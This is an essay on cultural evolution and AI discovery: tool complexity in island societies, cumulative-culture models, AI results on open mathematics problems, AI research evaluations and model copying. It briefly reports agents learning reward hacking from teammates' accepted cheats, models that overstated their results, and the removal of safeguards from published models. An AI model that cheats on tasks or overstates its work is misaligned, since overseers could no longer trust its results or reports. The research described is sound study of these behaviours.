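Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd (2010) looked for the effect of population size outside the laboratory by comparing the fishing and shellfish-gathering tools of ten island societies in Oceania around the time of early European contact. Larger populations generally had more kinds of tool and more complicated ones, and so did islands with more outside contact. Malekula had about 1,100 people and 13 kinds of tool, while Hawaii had about 275,000 people and 71 kinds. There were exceptions, such as the Trobriand Islands, which had 8,000 people and 19 kinds of tool, while Tikopia had 1,500 people and 22 kinds.

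Hawaii had about 250 times as many people as Malekula but only five or six times as many kinds of tool, so tool variety increased with population, but only weakly, which is consistent with a logarithmic relationship. The comparison can't show why. *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change* points out that large populations have more inventors, which is how the generation view could explain the pattern, and are also less likely to lose techniques by chance, which is how the spread view could explain it. Better tools also provide more food, which lets populations grow, so differences in population may partly be a result of differences in tools.

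Results from other parts of the world are mixed. In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) found that among 40 farming and herding groups, larger populations had more varied and more complex tools. But Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside another possible cause, and only two of them, Kline and Boyd's and one of farmers and herders, supported the prediction that larger populations have more complex tools. In four of the others, only the riskiness of the environment was related to complexity. People who may starve if a hunt fails have more reason to make specialised tools. The two favourable studies may have measured the effect of specialisation instead, since larger societies have more specialists, who get more practice at each craft.

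*Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, a reply by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, argues that the negative studies counted the wrong people. The model concerns everyone who shares information, which can be many more people than one group. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* notes that critics have pointed to small populations with very complex technology. The Netsilik might look like such a case, but they could also learn from other Inuit. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test. Unless researchers measure contact between groups, supporters can explain away any small group with complex tools. Kline and Boyd's study is more convincing partly because it took contact into account.

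The two sides also disagree about how people choose their teachers. Vaesen and colleagues say that children in small-scale societies learn mainly from their parents, not from the most skilled person in the population. In the simulations in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* and later ones by Vaesen and colleagues, population size makes no difference if people copy only their parents or only the most common behaviour. Henrich and colleagues reply that people usually learn from their parents first and later copy someone else who is clearly better. Among the Aka of central Africa, for instance, people say they learned most skills from a parent, but boys and young men learn hunting from great elephant hunters.

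Henrich had already considered such a mixture in 2004. If learners copy the best person with probability *p* and a parent otherwise, the equation becomes *p*(−α + β(γ + ln *N*)). This assumes that children lose nothing on average when they copy their parents, so skills change more slowly but the critical population stays the same. If they lose as much as other learners do, a hard skill survives mainly through the people who copy the best person, and the critical population is roughly *N*\*/*p*. For a skill with an α/β of 7, the critical population would rise from 616 to about 1,230 if half of learners copied the best person, and to about 12,300 if one in twenty did. Population size would still matter, but a small society would find it harder to keep its best techniques.

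Vaesen and colleagues also doubt that people abandon a tool when their skill declines. If fishers with nets catch 90 fish a day instead of 100, they may just accept the smaller catch or practise more. Henrich and colleagues answer that many tools fail completely when one part is missing. People who forget how to make bowstrings have no working bows, and they soon have no reason to remember how to shape the wood or feather the arrows.

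The same dependence between parts can also weaken the effect of population size. In *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014) used a definition, based on Herbert Simon's work, that calls a technology complex if its parts depend heavily on one another. Population size mattered much less in their models. Henrich and colleagues object that under these conditions even a small copying error often produces something unrelated to the original, so the models can't explain how such technologies arise or survive. This resembles Wentworth's problem of choices that work only in combination. A large population helps most when a nearly correct copy still works reasonably well.

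### Why copiers need inventive ancestors

All of these models start with people who already have skills worth copying. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) simulated how a species might reach that point. The simulation began with 50 groups of ten individuals who knew nothing. A larger brain could hold more knowledge but increased the risk of death, and knowledge reduced that risk. Individuals could learn alone or from others, and natural selection acted on their brain size and tendency to copy. Groups that knew more could support more members.

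The simulation ran for 200,000 generations, roughly the time since the human and chimpanzee lines split. Most simulated species came to rely mainly on individual learning. In a few, increases in knowledge, brain size and group size reinforced one another until an individual had less than one chance in a thousand of working out alone what the average member knew. Muthukrishna and colleagues count this as cumulative culture. Species that started with individual learners reached it only when copying was almost perfect. For species that started with only copiers, it was enough for learners to acquire, on average, more than about 85 percent of their teacher's knowledge.

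Even in a species of copiers, copying was useless at first because nobody knew anything, so individual learners soon replaced the copiers. Copying became common again only after individual learners had built up some knowledge. If they were poor learners, there was little to copy, and the species ended up with smaller brains. If they were very good learners, copying had trouble spreading unless it was extremely accurate. Muthukrishna and Henrich therefore list "smart ancestors" among the conditions for cumulative culture.

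So the spread view's account of human origins includes some generation of innovations, though it doesn't require much. Muthukrishna and colleagues suggest that the inventiveness of chimpanzees may have been enough. Markov and Markov (2020), in *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains*, obtained a similar runaway process in their own simulation, where animals could occasionally invent useful but mentally demanding behaviour.

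The simulation is less informative about what happened after this start. Muthukrishna and colleagues assumed that a bigger brain always makes its owner better at learning alone, even if the brain grew because copying was useful. A species that evolved for copying therefore also became more inventive. This may be realistic, but we can't use the simulation to determine how much of our later success came from copying and how much from the inventiveness that came with it.

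In *Beyond social learning*, Singh, Acerbi and colleagues (2021) argue that researchers have focused so much on copying that they neglect other things accumulation requires. They cite theoretical work in which producing new behaviour is just as important as preserving it, and they add that accurate copying helps only individuals willing to give up their old habits. They also mention the ability to imagine the future. In Langda, a village in New Guinea, learning to make stone adzes to the highest standard can take ten years or more, and few people would begin if they thought only about the next month. Language helps too, because learners can ask about what they don't understand.

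Singh and colleagues describe an experiment in which bumblebees could pull a string to get food. The technique spread from a single trained bee to most of the foragers in its colony, but hardly any bees discovered it on their own. The colony could preserve a useful technique but was unlikely to produce one, so the generation of innovations was the limit in this case.

Later experiments make it harder to say that only humans can learn more from others than they could discover alone. In 2024 Alice Bridges and colleagues trained bumblebees to open a two-step puzzle box that no untrained bee had opened. About a third of the bees that watched them learned the solution, although the first step brought no reward. In the same year Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues reported that 66 chimpanzees in Zambia had failed to solve a puzzle in three months. After the researchers taught the solution to one chimpanzee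 in each group, 14 others learned it. People devised the solution in both experiments, so the results show that these animals can learn a skill they could not invent themselves, but not that they would build one up over generations.

Wild chimpanzees may have accumulated a few improvements to their tools. Cassandra Gunasekaram and colleagues (2024) compared the genes and tools of chimpanzee populations across Africa and found that populations with the most complex sets of tools tended to be linked by past migration, even when they now live far apart. This fits the idea that contact between groups helps techniques accumulate, although similar environments could also have led chimpanzees to similar tools.

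Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman (2024) argue that many animal cultures can accumulate improvements but eventually reach a limit, while human culture is open-ended. They think human culture is open-ended partly because people can hold a long sequence of steps in mind and see how each contributes to a distant goal. If they are right, copying alone doesn't explain why human culture kept growing, because people must also be able to think about the complicated things they copy.

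## What AI models take from people and what they discover

In 2025, several prominent researchers argued that language models could do little more than pass on the knowledge they absorb from text. Mathematical results from 2026 have weakened their case, although it is harder to say where the new ideas came from.

### A technology for using what others know

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that large models are a new way of using information other people have gathered, as writing, print and internet search once were, rather than intelligent agents. In their view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is really dealing with thousands of earlier job applicants, whose letters the model has condensed.

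They also compare models to markets. A price condenses what huge numbers of buyers and sellers know into one figure, and a producer can act on it without understanding the rest of the economy. A language model condenses text in a similar way and loses much of the detail. Unlike a library catalogue, it can then rearrange the material, for example by turning a plain argument into flowery prose.

Farrell and colleagues don't count this as intelligence. People and other animals perceive a changing world, build models of it and revise them when new evidence arrives, while a language model only estimates which words are likely to come next. They therefore expect language models to be most accurate in situations common in their training data and least accurate in new ones, and they don't think larger models will be different in kind. In Henrich's model, such a technology makes inventions easier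 to copy but leaves the inventing to people. They write that "without innovation, there would be no point to imitation." They see no reason in principle why a machine couldn't look for the truth itself, but in 2025 they considered all such machines very far from human abilities.

This is a good description of what training on text rewards. A model gets a lower penalty for predicting what the writer wrote, whether or not it was true. But predicting text well sometimes takes more than remembering text. For example, a model can best predict the last line of a long calculation if it can do the calculation. Developers were also training models by trial and reward by the time the article appeared. Farrell and colleagues mainly discuss the kind in which employees rate the model's answers, which is another way of absorbing human judgement. Their argument doesn't cover training in which a computer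 runs the model's program and reports whether it works.

### Teapots and blickets

Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Alison Gopnik, a psychologist who studies how children learn, had tested this idea in experiments reported in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (2023). In one, participants had to choose a ruler, a teapot or a stove to draw a circle without a compass. The ruler is more closely associated with a compass, but the teapot has a round base to trace. Children aged three to seven chose the useful object in such problems about 85 percent of the time, and adults about 96 percent. GPT-4, the best of the language models, chose it about 76 percent of the time, and an older OpenAI model less than 10 percent. When asked only which objects belong together, GPT-4 did about as well as people.

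In this test the usual associations lead to the wrong answer, so it separates two things that Yaman and colleagues' pictures of stones and branches mixed together. The older model behaved as the cultural technology thesis predicts. GPT-4 fits the thesis less well, because it usually rejected the ruler despite having much the same kind of training on text.

The other test used a "blicket detector", a machine that lights up when certain objects (the blickets) are on it. Four-year-olds can often work out the rule by trying different combinations. Yiu and colleagues reported that the language models they tried struggled with this. Anthony GX-Chen and colleagues returned to the task in *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (2025), with newer models that could choose their own experiments. The models were good at finding rules in which any one blicket is enough, but much worse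 at finding rules that require two blickets at once. Adults make the same mistake, and young children are less prone to it. The models improved when the researchers made them list possible rules and cross off those the evidence ruled out.

These results are out of date because the models in both studies are far weaker than those of late 2026. We would learn little from repeating the tests, because the teapot problem and its answer have been in print since 2023. A fair test needs a problem whose answer nobody has written down, such as an open problem in mathematics.

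### The mathematics of 2026

At first, AI helped with open math problems mostly by finding what people had already done. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reports that AI tools had helped reclassify about 100 of the mathematician Paul Erdős's open problems as solved since October 2025, mainly by finding forgotten solutions in the literature. In many cases a model had combined known theorems, often in conversation with a mathematician. In at least two, it had produced an original proof with little human help. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying around this time that AI was good at going through a long list of problems and "knocking off the easiest".

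That description soon went out of date. In May 2026 the AI company OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem open since 1946. *About FrontierMath*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, treats it as proof that AI can make highly significant contributions to mathematics on its own. On 6 October OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, working with its Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers.

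djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. This is more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 together, and the earlier record for a single year was four. Some of these solutions came from AI alone and others from people with heavy AI assistance, so the count measures what AI has made possible and not what it did unaided.

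Counterexamples were a minority of the AI results in two mathematical datasets, though a sceptic might suspect that AI is mainly good at finding them. A fast machine can try a great many numbers, and one failure is enough to disprove a statement about all numbers, whereas a general proof has to cover every case. Among djbinder's top 300 problems, counterexamples made up only a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 78 of the 372 results in OpenAI's October release, or 21 percent, were counterexamples.

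The amount of computing also rules out blind search. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, and it got results on 372 of them, or roughly 9 percent. It fully solved 63 percent of those 372 and proved special cases of another 27 percent. Leech and colleagues estimate that a typical result used 1 to 20 million tokens and cost $100 to $1,000. If a 60-page proof takes about 50,000 tokens to write, 20 million tokens are enough for only 400 drafts. By Wentworth's arithmetic, 400 blind tests cover fewer than nine yes-or-no choices, so the model's search must have been very well directed.

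It could have got that idea from what it had read or from an ability to reason that it had developed in training. The results give examples of both, usually in the same proof. One of OpenAI's papers proves a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is that the points where a certain function equals zero, which all lie within a vertical strip, are on the strip's centre line. Nobody had ruled out zeros in any part of the strip except a narrowing sliver. The model ruled them out in an eighth of the strip's width on each side. According to Leech and colleagues, its 199-page paper introduces a new sieve (a tool for counting numbers with certain properties) but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

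The mathematician Roman Sauer describes an example of this borrowing in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). A favourite trick of his is to replace a geometric space with a stand-in from ergodic theory, a quite different branch of mathematics. Two of OpenAI's solutions use the trick and the papers that developed it, on problems that Sauer says "could not be farther apart". He calls the solutions "deeply creative". People developed the trick, but nobody, including Sauer, who knew it best, had seen that it would work on these problems.

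Sometimes an AI result owes more to people. RTVE's *El "juego de ecuaciones" que acercó a matemáticos españoles* (2026) reports that after OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, it amended the announcement to acknowledge Spanish researchers. The headline quotes the researchers as saying "the method is ours". Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *El problema de Navier-Stokes, resuelto* (2026) calls Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez Zoroa the real protagonists, since Córdoba had been getting steadily better results on the problem for years.

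Muthukrishna and Henrich would recognise all of this as recombination. A model that has read nearly everything has an enormous advantage at this, because no mathematician knows more than a small fraction of the existing techniques. But breadth can't be the whole explanation, because ten thousand techniques make about 50 million pairs. A model that can write only a few hundred drafts has to pick out the promising pair from millions of useless ones, and then make the two techniques fit together.

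Another sign that an idea is new is that other people can build on it, which would be surprising if the idea only repeated what experts already knew. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that a week after the unit distance counterexample appeared, human researchers adapted its main technique to disprove another major conjecture. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the "clever new ideas" in the October papers could use them for all sorts of new things.

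### What one proof borrowed

We can trace the borrowing more closely for the invariant subspace problem, because Claude's paper acknowledges what the model read while working on it. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) describes the problem and the proof.

When a globe turns, every point on its axis stays on the axis. The axis is an invariant subspace of the rotation, meaning a smaller space within the whole that the rotation never moves points out of. A rotation is an example of an operator, a linear rule that turns each vector into a vector. In a space with complex coordinates and a finite number of dimensions, at least two, every operator has an invariant subspace other than the whole space and the single point zero. Mathematicians often use this fact to break an operator into simpler pieces. The invariant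 subspace problem is whether the fact still holds in ℓ², the space of infinite lists of numbers whose squared sizes add up to a finite total. There, the operator must be bounded, meaning there is a limit to how many times longer it can make a vector, and the subspace must be closed, meaning it contains the limit of every convergent sequence inside it.

People had worked on this for decades. In 1954 Aronszajn and Smith proved that compact operators, an important class, always have invariant subspaces. In 1973 Victor Lomonosov extended this to all operators that commute with a compact one. (Two operators commute if it makes no difference which you apply first.) In the 1980s Per Enflo and Charles Read built operators with no invariant subspaces, but in more general spaces than ℓ². In 2013 Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo announced a proof that every operator on a space like ℓ² has an invariant subspace,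 but withdrew it after learning of a gap. Enflo announced a proof of the same claim in 2023.

The answer turned out to be no. In a five-page paper that Anthropic published on 2 December 2026, Claude constructs an operator on ℓ² with no invariant subspaces apart from the two trivial ones. The operator is the limit of a sequence in which each operator extends a nilpotent operator on a larger finite space. Applying a nilpotent operator enough times turns every vector into zero. Claude then supposes that the limit has a nontrivial invariant subspace and derives a contradiction.

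On 5 November, while working on the proof, Claude read a construction from a result OpenAI had published in October. That result concerned hyperinvariant subspaces, which must be invariant under every operator that commutes with the original one. An operator can lack these and still have ordinary invariant subspaces, so OpenAI had solved an easier problem.

*Matemáticas y sus fronteras* identifies the technical difference between the two constructions. Both assemble an operator from blocks, but OpenAI keeps the blocks apart with projections that commute with the operator. A projection *P* maps the whole space onto a smaller one and leaves the vectors already there unchanged. If *P* commutes with the operator *T* and *x* is any vector in the smaller space, then *Tx* = *TPx* = *PTx*, so *Tx* is in the smaller space too. The smaller space is therefore invariant under *T*, and a solution to the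 harder problem must not have such a space. Claude could not reuse OpenAI's design as it stood, so it coupled copies of the same block by small perturbations. It had the proof on 14 November, nine days after reading OpenAI's construction.

Claude thus inherited the problem, a good deal of knowledge about where a counterexample could not be, and a design that almost worked, and it contributed the change that made the design work. Boyd and colleagues could compare this to the kayak keel, another one-step improvement to an existing design. Wentworth could answer that nobody would find this step by making random changes, because finding it required understanding which part of the design kept it from working. Both descriptions are accurate. We would learn more from knowing whether Claude could have solved the problem without reading OpenAI's construction, and how many human specialists had read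 it and tried.

Anthropic also published a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) ran it through three independent checkers, which all accepted it, and confirmed that the formal statement matches the original problem. The mathematician Cătălin Badea soon wrote a step-by-step explanation, so the idea has begun to spread among people as well.

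### How reward can produce something nobody wrote

The clearest case of a machine that discovered things without copying people is AlphaGo Zero, which David Silver and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2017. It learned the board game Go from the rules alone. Its neural network looks at a position and gives two outputs: *p*, a probability for each possible move, and *v*, an estimate of who will win. Before each move the program uses the network to explore how the game might continue, in 1,600 simulations. This search produces a better set of move probabilities, π. When the game is over, the program knows the result *z*, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce

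(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p*,

plus a small term that keeps the weights from growing too large. The first part makes the network better at predicting the winner. The second is the same kind of penalty that a language model receives for its next-token predictions, except that the network learns to predict the moves its own search preferred instead of the moves a person made. A better network makes the next search better, which gives the network something better to imitate.

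After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. It had rediscovered many of the standard opening sequences that human players worked out over centuries, and it later dropped some of them for variations of its own. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. This network predicted those moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training.

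The result is strong evidence that a machine can accumulate knowledge without other minds to copy from. But the machine needed a game with exact rules and a definite result, which it could play millions of times. A program that began by typing random letters would never produce a valid proof, so it would never receive a reward to learn from. Language models avoid this problem by first learning from people's writing, after which they produce correct attempts often enough to learn from the rewards.

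This raises the possibility that reward only brings out what the model already learned from text. In a common form of the training, a setting called β limits how far the model can move from its earlier behaviour. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the ideal outcome multiplies the odds of a right answer by e^(1/β). With β at 0.2, the odds rise by a factor of about 148, which would raise a 0.1 percent chance of success to about 13 percent. If the model had no chance of producing an answer before this training, it would still have none afterwards.

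Yang Yue and colleagues found evidence for this possibility in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). Models trained with reward solved more problems on the first attempt. But when the researchers allowed many attempts at each problem, the original models solved at least as many, and often more. Reward training seemed to make good answers more frequent without adding new ones. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia disagreed in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a model for much longer on a wider range of tasks, and it solved some problems that the original model failed no matter how many attempts it made.

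Even if reward only makes a model more reliable at steps it can already take, it can bring new results within reach. Suppose a proof has ten steps, and the model gets each one right 10 percent of the time. It will find the whole proof about once in ten billion attempts, which in practice means never. If practice on easier problems raises the success rate for each step to 80 percent, the model will find the proof about 11 percent of the time. Since the model could take each step before this practice, whether the proof is old knowledge brought out or something new depends partly on how many attempts we count as possible.

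Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from 2025, uses trial and selection without changing a model's weights. People supply a starting program and a second program that scores it. A language model suggests changes to the code, and the system runs and scores each new version and stores the best ones. It then shows some of these to the language model as a basis for more suggestions. One of its discoveries is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 grids of numbers, including complex numbers, with 48 multiplications. The school method takes 64, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49.

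AlphaEvolve resembles the populations in Yaman and colleagues' simulation, since its language models supply informed guesses and its store of programs preserves the successful ones. Its designers found that the system did worse when it couldn't build on earlier programs, and also when they replaced its language models with a single weaker one. So its discoveries depended both on good suggestions and on accumulating them.

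### Models as AI researchers

Mathematical proofs are unusually easy to check. Research on AI is a harder test, because researchers often have to decide what is worth trying and whether a result means anything. Many forecasts about AI also depend on this kind of research.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. If the human method had raised a score from 60 to 80, for example, the models would have reached 63 and 60.4. Their reports also overstated their results.

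Two newer models already had information about the human method before the test. They did better, but still did not fully solve the task. This matters for the spread view because it shows that a model can have information about an idea without getting the full benefit from it. The test can't measure how much better the newer models had become at inventing, since they no longer needed to invent the method.

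Jaffe and Sherburn reached a much more favourable result in *TasteVal* (October 2026). They gave Claude Opus 5.5 and 24 recruited experts eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model and the experts decided which experiments to run and what to conclude, while the same coding agent did the practical work for everyone, so programming skill made no difference. Opus 5.5 needed only about 43 percent as much computing power to get as far as the best human attempt on each task, which made it 2.3 times as efficient. Models' efficiency on this test has doubled about every three months since December 2025, which would put the best model of that month at roughly a quarter of the experts' level.

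These results are compatible if choosing the next experiment is a different skill from thinking of a new method. In *TasteVal*, every experiment returns a measurement, so a researcher who interprets it well can improve step by step. The method in Epoch's test may have needed several changes at once. The two tests also used different models, so part of the difference could be due to progress in the models. Earlier in 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let agents improve a training program by themselves, and they mostly made small changes to existing settings. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* quotes him as saying that the improvements were "real" but not yet novel research, and that the agents seemed "cagey" about open-ended ideas.

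Epoch's staff reported a similar weakness in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). They gave six recent models tasks from their own jobs and graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of employees. No model met the standard on any task, although Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

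The last two habits may explain the first. A researcher who can't tell a promising result from a dull one has no reason to drop a familiar idea for a better one. These models could produce alternatives but, unlike the individuals in Rendell's tournament, were poor at judging them. Kirgis and colleagues had found something similar in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), where agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions but the researchers who posed the questions rejected both results.

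AI research involves many abilities, and a model can be excellent at some and weak at others. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* divides the work into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. The newsletter Import AI predicts huge further gains in engineering but finds little evidence that AI can produce "big paradigm-shifting insights". People rarely have such insights either, so a few years without one from AI would not be strong evidence that AI can't have them.

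### Why checking matters so much

In these results, AI discovers most where a machine can check the answers. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports the same pattern in tests of research ability, where agents have made progress on tasks whose success is easy to verify. To see how large this effect could be, suppose a model produces one right answer in every thousand attempts, and each attempt costs $1 of computing.

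| Price of a check | Wrong answers that pass | Spending per right answer found | Share of passing answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | None | $1,010 | 100% |
| 1 cent | 1 in 100 | $1,010 | 9% |
| $1,000 | None | About $1 million | 100% |

The same model is a thousand times more expensive to use when each check requires a $1,000 experiment. A check that lets through one wrong answer in a hundred is nearly as bad, because ten out of eleven apparent discoveries will be false and somebody has to sort them out. Lean is close to the first row, but only 42 percent of the results in OpenAI's October release came with a complete Lean proof. OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues regard as normal for research at this level.

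Checks that take little effort also help in training, because developers can reward a model for millions of right answers without reading them. They also make long problems easier to divide. A mathematician can prove a theorem through smaller results, called lemmas, and Lean can check each one separately. This turns a problem where every choice has to be right at once into several much smaller ones. By contrast, a new way of training AI may show no benefit until all its parts are in place.

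Machine checking may let people accept ideas they could not follow. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, notes that Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in four pages and published the formal proof as an archive of 17 million lines of Lean. Nobody will read all of it. Mathematicians can now rely on a proof without understanding why it works, much as manioc cooks relied on their recipe, except that a computer has checked every step of the proof.

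However, mathematics is unusual in other ways besides being easy to check. Its results are almost entirely in writing, so a model that has read the literature is missing less of what specialists know than it would be in surgery or laboratory biology. A proof needs no materials or equipment. AI companies have also put a lot of effort into mathematics, partly because success there is easy to demonstrate. Any of these differences could produce much of the same pattern. Go suggests that easy checking can be enough without any human writing, but Go is small and closed compared with mathematics.

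We are also more likely to notice discoveries in fields where they are easy to check. If a model produced an important new idea about the causes of the French Revolution, historians might argue about it for years, and it would not appear in a count like djbinder's. So the lack of similar results in other fields is partly due to how slowly people recognise good ideas there.

The evidence is weakest on the question that divides the two views. Every model behind the results of 2026 learned from text before it learned from reward, and the companies don't publish comparisons that would separate the contributions of the two. OpenAI says that most of its October results came from one prompt to one agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). This shows that the agent didn't need collaborators at that moment, but it had already absorbed the work of generations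 of mathematicians, including Sauer's trick. Those mathematicians would count as part of its collective brain, even though they never met it.

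## How AI systems copy from one another

AI systems can also get knowledge from other AI systems. A developer can copy a model's weights, train a new model on an existing model's answers, let agents read one another's files and messages, or publish a method for everyone to use. The fidelity of these channels ranges from perfect to poor, so the channel largely determines how much of what one AI learns reaches the others.

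### Copying weights

A copy of a model's weights can do everything the original could do when its training ended. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. A connection that carries ten gigabits a second can move it in under 15 minutes, while a large training run takes weeks or months.

The file of a model's weights includes its tacit knowledge, the know-how that its holder cannot fully put into words. A master adze maker in Langda has such knowledge in the connections between brain cells, but nobody can read those connections or write them into another brain. An apprentice gets only what the master can show and say, and has to rebuild the rest through years of practice. Nobody fully understands a model's weights, but a computer can still copy them. In Henrich's model of skills, this reduces the learner's usual shortfall to zero, so a thousand new copies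 all start work with the full skill.

The copy does not include anything the original learned on the job. As *TerraLingua* (2026) notes, agents usually work with fixed weights, so whatever they find out stays in text, such as a conversation or a file of notes. A developer can copy the whole text exactly, but a summary may lose a lot. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured this loss while studying how agents pick up cheating. Of the agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 70 percent cheated on a new problem later in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of agents that had not seen one. When fresh agents took over with only the earlier agents' written notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent, so most of the effect was lost.

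A model is easy to copy, but running the copies takes a lot of computing power. The Chinese company Moonshot AI stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, because it couldn't meet demand (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). The company planned to publish the model's weights, which would let other organisations run it on their own machines.

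A company can block this channel by keeping its weights private, unless somebody steals them. Once it publishes them, it can't take them back. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) says in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that users can also remove a published model's safeguards.

### Distillation

A rival that can't get a model's weights may still be able to ask the model questions. In distillation, developers train a "student" model on a "teacher" model's answers or demonstrations of tasks.

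The student learns more from each answer if its developers can see the probability *p* that the teacher gives to each possible next token. They can then adjust the student's probabilities *q* to reduce the penalty −Σ *p* log *q*. AlphaGo Zero's training used the same kind of penalty to make the network imitate its own search. If the teacher gives three possible next words probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 percent, the student can learn all three figures from one example. Developers who receive only text see just one of the words and would have to ask many times to estimate the percentages.

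In either case, the student learns only from the teacher's outputs. If a skill appears in one answer in 10,000, a random sample of 5,000 answers has a 61 percent chance of containing no example of it. Developers therefore choose questions that bring out the skills they want. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, and reports that distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do but can preserve selected skills in a smaller model that costs less to run.

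A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction of copying from another AI system is that the result of one expensive query can be reused. A team pays once for the answer to a difficult question and can then use it to train any number of models.

Distillation is hard to block because customers receive the same text whether they want to use an answer or train a model on it. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competitors, but distillation is not illegal. When American officials complained about it to Chinese regulators in July 2026, the regulators defended it as a standard technique.

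Losses can build up when each model learns from the one before. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) had a language model write 50,000 passages and trained a fresh copy of the original model on them. That copy wrote the passages for the next generation, and so on for ten generations. Rare forms disappeared before common ones. They also measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar grammar. This score rose to 0.47 by the third generation, as the language became more regular, and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth.

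The structure lasted only when another model scored the passages and the researchers kept the best 70 percent, not when they kept a random 70 percent. So checking matters here, as it did for Enquist's critical learners. The experiment used small models from 2023. It also added no new human writing after the start, so developers who mix in other sources should lose less.

The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on breakthroughs made elsewhere. Rogers's copiers were similarly dependent, since they did well only while others were still finding things out.

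### How far behind the followers are

Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, give a rough idea of how long a new ability stays with the companies that had it first. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the time between the release of each model's weights and the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind when its weights came out |
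|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

A model falls another day behind each day after its release. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November 2026 and was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, when it was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind.

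The lag appears to be longer in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, Barry compared GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model in that field, with earlier closed models. Epoch AI had found an average lag of only four months in general ability since January. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated a cybersecurity lag of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025, and in December AISI reported that the gap had broadly held.

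Most of these figures probably understate the true gap between developers. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they hadn't released. The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare a model, deliberately or not, for a public test but not for questions they have never seen.

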